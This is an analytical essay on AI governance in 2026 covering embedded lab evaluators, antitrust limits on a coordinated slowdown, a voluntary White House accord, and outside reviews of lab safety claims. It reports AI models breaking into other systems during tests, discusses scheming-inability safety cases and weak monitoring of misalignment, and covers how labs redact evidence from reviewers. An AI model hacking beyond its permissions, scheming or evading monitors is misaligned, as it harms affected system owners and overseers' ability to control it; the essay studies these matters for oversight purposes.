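Karpf (2026) made a better objection to the evaluators in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have influence because a government can impose serious penalties on the bank. An evaluator from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, can embarrass a lab but can't fine it. Embarrassment is a much weaker threat, though it seems to have moved OpenAI to act more than once.

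Anthropic kept this promise at least in part. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. That counts as a changed practice on the five-grade scale, though it changes who can observe the lab and not how fast the lab develops AI.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they sell. If the leading labs agreed to improve their models more slowly, customers might get less capable products than they would under competition, and a court could find the agreement illegal even if the labs' motive was safety. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

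Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for legislation or an exemption to work on safety. His answer covers steps a lab can take without consulting a rival, such as admitting evaluators or strengthening its own monitoring. It also covers sharing information about dangerous flaws, which labs can probably do at fairly low legal risk. Amodei needed help mainly with an agreement on how fast to advance, which is much harder to defend legally, so the two men disagreed less than Altman's answer suggests.

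*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead. The suspicion was reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or ways to keep out smaller competitors. A narrow waiver with officials in the room would reduce that danger. Congress could also avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, since labs obeying a law would not need an agreement with their rivals.

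On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They may struggle to prove this, because courts generally require more evidence of a conspiracy than similar public statements. But the case gives company lawyers a reason to advise their chief executives to say less about slowing down, and it makes Amodei's legal worry harder to dismiss as an excuse.

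In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators, who could tell labs which conversations they consider acceptable without changing the law. Guidance would help with talks about security flaws or testing methods. It would help less with an agreement to limit the speed of development, because private customers could still sue even if regulators chose not to.

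### The accord of 29 September

Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that each company would set up four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

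1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also ensures that the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
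4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running and checking the controls, and makes sure that the company corrects what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They accepted that lawmakers or regulators might eventually have good reason to make these steps compulsory, and said that they would take the steps in any case. A presidential signature on a voluntary document does not change antitrust law, so the companies have no special protection if they use those meetings to discuss how fast to develop AI.

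The clause on hacking followed the summer's break-ins, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies accepted no penalty for breaking the accord and no limit on how fast they develop models. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

The third layer was still a real concession, because neither the 2023 commitments nor California's SB 53 includes outside audits. But a company can hire an auditor without delaying a model, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered to let evaluators in.

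The audits' usefulness depends on what the auditors can examine. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could comply by asking an auditor whether its existing controls operate as designed, even if they are badly designed. The employee-like access Amodei proposed would make that harder, but the signatories did not promise it.

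Those present disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the accord as a finished success. Trump also used the day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" by executive order, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the order did not change the legal definition.

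### From the accord to the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members included Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early November Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

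Trump had moved from denying the danger to acknowledging part of it, but his opposition to strict rules had hardly changed. The accord fit both positions because it let him respond to public concern without asking Congress for a law.

The White House set deadlines on 3 December, when it said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, which they could not judge from the September text. However, the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the early contracts may give little detail on what counts as a good control.

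The accord is only a promise until the companies act, but these dates make it firmer than the White House commitments of 2023, which mostly had no deadlines. A company that missed a date would embarrass itself and the president who announced the accord, and some of these companies may care more about their relations with the president than about a small fine.

### The case for self-policing

Vance said at the signing that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump had promised the same day not to "stifle" a technology he expected to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Huang, whose company sells chips to the labs, gave a commercial argument: "Safety is how trust is earned." On this view, companies already have a reason to control their models, and regulation could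 end America's lead over China without making anyone much safer.

The best argument for the accord is probably its speed. Trump got the heads of six companies to sign it 17 days after Amodei's essay. California had taken far longer to pass SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act was still before Congress. Legislators could also learn what works from the first audits. Defenders of the 2023 commitments had made a similar argument.

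Critics doubted AI companies' incentive to restrain themselves. In a commentary summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek argued that morality was a poor basis for regulating such powerful technology and was unlikely to guide corporate boards. Karpf, writing before the accord, argued that the public can't rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, citing Amodei's failure to delay Anthropic's share sale. OpenAI did delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu noted that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

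The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care supports the critics, since that programme also lacked penalties. The White House could still put pressure on companies if they believe that failure would lead to a law, but Trump weakened that threat in November by opposing any robust regulation. Some of the pressure to comply also comes from California, New York and the European Commission, which the White House has been trying to restrain.

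Anthropic wanted more than self-policing. Its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier. He published these after signing the accord, which makes it less likely that he wanted voluntary promises to forestall a law, though he also risks fairly little by supporting a law that the president opposes.

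### What voters had to do with it

Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November. Polls had shown since 2023 that Americans worried about AI, but worry alone had evidently not been enough to make Congress pass a general safety law.

More people were paying attention in September 2026. Berkowitz described a "sudden surge of public and congressional outrage" after the Anthropic researcher's resignation. Newsweek reported that opposition to data centres was forcing candidates to deal with an unfamiliar political situation. This is weak evidence that opponents wanted safer models, since they may have been thinking about electricity bills or land. But the opposition gave candidates a reason to avoid looking too friendly to AI companies.

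Culpepper's account of salience predicts that politicians will do something visible at such a time, and the administration did. The election probably helps explain why the accord came in September. If it were the whole explanation, we would expect the administration to lose interest after the vote. Trump's statement of 19 November fits that pattern, but the deadlines announced on 3 December do not. The president may also have wanted to prevent another incident, or his task force may simply have carried on with its work.

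### Britain and the Paris Call

Governments elsewhere also chose agreements over new laws that autumn. A British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In Paris on 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a call for outside testing "where appropriate" and for sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris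 Call's testing requirements were weaker than those in the accord Google and Meta had signed in September, so the burden of testing is unlikely to be the two companies' main reason for staying out. They may have disliked the promise to share alerts, or seen less to gain from pleasing Paris than from pleasing Washington.

### What was asked and what was granted

| Request | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
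|---|---|---|
| US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing | Lab employees | No such effort, but a hotline with China for reporting incidents |
| Embedded evaluators in every frontier lab | Amodei | Under way at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI; six companies promised outside auditors or evaluators |
| Common limits on the speed of development | Amodei | None |
| A narrow antitrust waiver | Amodei | Disputed, with most of the Chamber's experts against a formal exemption |
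| A national testing law with power to block unsafe models | Anthropic | None |

The employees came closest to getting what they wanted when Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September. Amodei praised the White House for steps towards the hotline and for encouraging further cooperation. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down wider cooperation despite progress at the summit. A hotline helps two governments deal with an accident, but to slow development together they would also need to agree on limits and find a way to check each other's data centres.

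In 2023 outsiders asked for a slowdown and the labs declined. By 2026 the leaders of at least three labs said they wanted one, and the main obstacle had become the US government's refusal to impose it. Trump insisted that any guardrails must not leave America far behind China, much the same condition that labs had long set about falling behind each other. Amodei shares part of the president's concern, since he also insists that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He proposes blocking sales of advanced chips to China so that American labs could slow down without losing their lead. If the lead is large enough, the United States could carry out part of the slowdown without China's agreement. That would weaken the administration's reason for refusing a domestic speed limit, but the administration would first have to accept that the country can safely give up some of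 its lead.

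## Outside reviews and scorecards of lab safety

Outsiders were judging labs' safety work well before six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors. Sometimes a lab shows private evidence to a reviewer it has invited, but it usually keeps some control over what the reviewer can publish. Campaigners also grade labs without permission, using whatever information they can find.

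### What METR concluded about Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long report, *Risk Report* (2026), arguing that catastrophic risk from its models was low. The part on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment.

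METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed this argument with Anthropic's cooperation. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

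The reason for the agreement matters for Anthropic's next models. If the current models are safe because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, that reason will stop applying as new models become more capable.

METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

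Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing this, although METR agreed with its main conclusion, and a review calling its models dangerous would have been harder to accept.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed because of what had emerged since Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

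Anthropic responded to these earlier reviews mostly by revising its reports. In both March and May, METR reviewed an original version and a revised one, and said it expected the public text to change accordingly. According to METR (2026), Anthropic also showed it five passages missing from the public version for the March review and answered more than two dozen questions.

The clearest change around the October review was in METR's access to Anthropic. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic linked this to Dario Amodei's promise in September and to the accord. Anthropic had commented on METR's review before publication, so the criticism may have contributed, but the earlier promise is enough to explain the timing.

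### The DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind did less to help its reviewers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had published a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable enough.

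*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outsiders from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published material.

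The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and they could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They judged that DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model would lack the dangerous abilities in real use.

The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more, without anyone having to hide anything. Their other example, a 2012 trading error at Knight Capital, is weaker because it cost about $460 million, less than half the $1 billion threshold they had set for severe financial harm.

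DeepMind could fairly object that the reviewers judged a research paper by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model. The reviewers acknowledged that they did not know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make that decision. But a company can easily clear this up by stating what a safety case is for. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

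### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute can grade AI labs without their consent. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Ten of these covered information sharing, nine covered current harms, and six covered risk assessment. Safety frameworks, governance and existential safety had four each. Existential safety concerns preparation for extreme failures, such as losing control of a model.

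The reviewers relied largely on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures. They filled some of the gaps with a survey, which five companies answered.

| Company | Answered survey | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) | D+ | B- |
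| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C (2.01) | D | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ (1.32) | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | No | D | F (0.65) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | D- |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering let them supply evidence that the reviewers would otherwise have missed, but companies with more safety work to report may also have been more willing to answer.

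Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that labs at first had little to no interest in taking part, and that the higher response "shows that they care". The response at least shows that more labs now think it worth giving their own account, and filling in a questionnaire counts as an acknowledgement on the five-grade scale.

Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. It publishes its models' weights, so the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. The company also said that letting a handful of firms decide in private what is safe for everyone was itself a risk. This is a reasonable complaint about any indicator that rewards a company for controlling how people use its models, and the survey would have been a good place to make it. But it doesn't explain Mistral's D- for information sharing, since a company that publishes its weights can also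 publish its safety tests.

The institute also campaigns, and several of its reviewers, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share its concerns about advanced AI. A less worried panel might have given every company a higher grade for existential safety. The ranking would probably have changed less, because a general fear of AI is no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to xAI.

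Even an unbiased grade would provide little information about a particular model. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use, and recommends that buyers use the index mainly to compare how companies govern themselves.

### Better conduct or better paperwork?

Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI all received bad publicity from the previous edition. Seven months later, Meta's grade had risen slightly, while the other two had fallen from D to F. A poor grade was evidently not enough to make a company improve, and Meta might have improved even without a poor grade.

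Meta's rise also shows that a company can gain marks for disclosure while promising less. The institute credited its more detailed framework despite the weakened pause clause. All nine companies scored higher for information sharing than for existential safety. Scorecards are better at rewarding disclosure than conduct because graders can read a published document but can only infer how a lab behaves when a test goes wrong. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they scored the White House commitments.

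There is better evidence that an invited review changed what a lab did, even before the reviewers published anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests before disclosing three break-ins in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It might eventually have found the missing set without the review.

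Uninvited critics sometimes get a substantive answer too. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode AI listed nine things that he thought cast doubt on Anthropic's commitment to safety. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied at length and accepted that the company could have handled three of them better. One of the three was a letter to Congress that blamed its models' break-ins on a faulty test setup instead of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position. Amodei defended the decision to drop the unconditional promise to pause. Reversing that decision would have been much harder than correcting a badly worded letter.

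### Does criticism make labs share less?

Barrett and colleagues worried that publishing their review might discourage labs from releasing safety cases. DeepMind had published more of its reasoning than most developers do, and the review listed many faults. A lab that publishes no safety case avoids this kind of review. The AI Safety Index partly counters this incentive, because companies lose marks for not disclosing information.

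Anthropic's dealings with METR suggest that criticism does not have to end cooperation. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and five months later METR had more access than ever. But by then Anthropic had publicly promised that access, so it could not have withdrawn it quietly.

Giving METR more access did not give the public more evidence. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review. METR had much broader access for a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general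 terms what was missing.

The redactions probably have more to do with the subject matter than with resentment of METR's criticism. Rivals would want evidence about what makes research faster, and under Ding's model of safety warnings, releasing it could prompt them to pursue the same gains.

Confidentiality can change how readers understand a risk. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the estimate but sounded more certain than the private version. METR's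 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk was low but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

### What reviewers are free to say

METR was unusually frank about these pressures in an earlier project covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which was an improvement on some of METR's previous arrangements. But any company could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, so readers might never have known if one had left because its results were alarming.

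METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important enough, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice can be justified on its own, but together they make the published report gentler than one by a reviewer who could not lose access.

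Payment creates a similar problem, because a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to keep the client happy. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services to large companies. But a reviewer who takes no fee can still depend on a lab for access, as METR does.

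Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks many of METR's employees would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated.

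METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that these ties have not silenced it, though outsiders cannot tell whether METR would have been harsher without them. Accountants' rules would also be hard to apply in a field where few people have the necessary skills and many know each other. The rules would make more sense for senior reviewers who sign the conclusions than for everyone on a team.

Under terms announced in October, six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and the company cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

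### What independent auditing would change

A legal duty to undergo audits could stop labs from quietly opting out of review and make reviewers less dependent on a lab's goodwill. This would work best if someone other than the lab chose the auditor and set the audit's scope, which the White House accord leaves to the companies. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Barrett and colleagues propose that a lab withholding evidence should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

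Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because labs' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants outside reviewers to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then assess both the risk and the quality of the reviewers' work. Labs could also copy safety methods that worked elsewhere, which is hard now because competitors rarely share such details in private.

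That last benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for its redactions, which is to keep rivals from learning too much. The conflict is smaller for evidence about monitoring failures than for evidence about faster research, because a rival that learns how a monitor failed gains little speed and may fix its own monitor. Some details would still have to stay private so that attackers could not use them. If an audit law had no rules on publication, each lab would decide for itself what to withhold.
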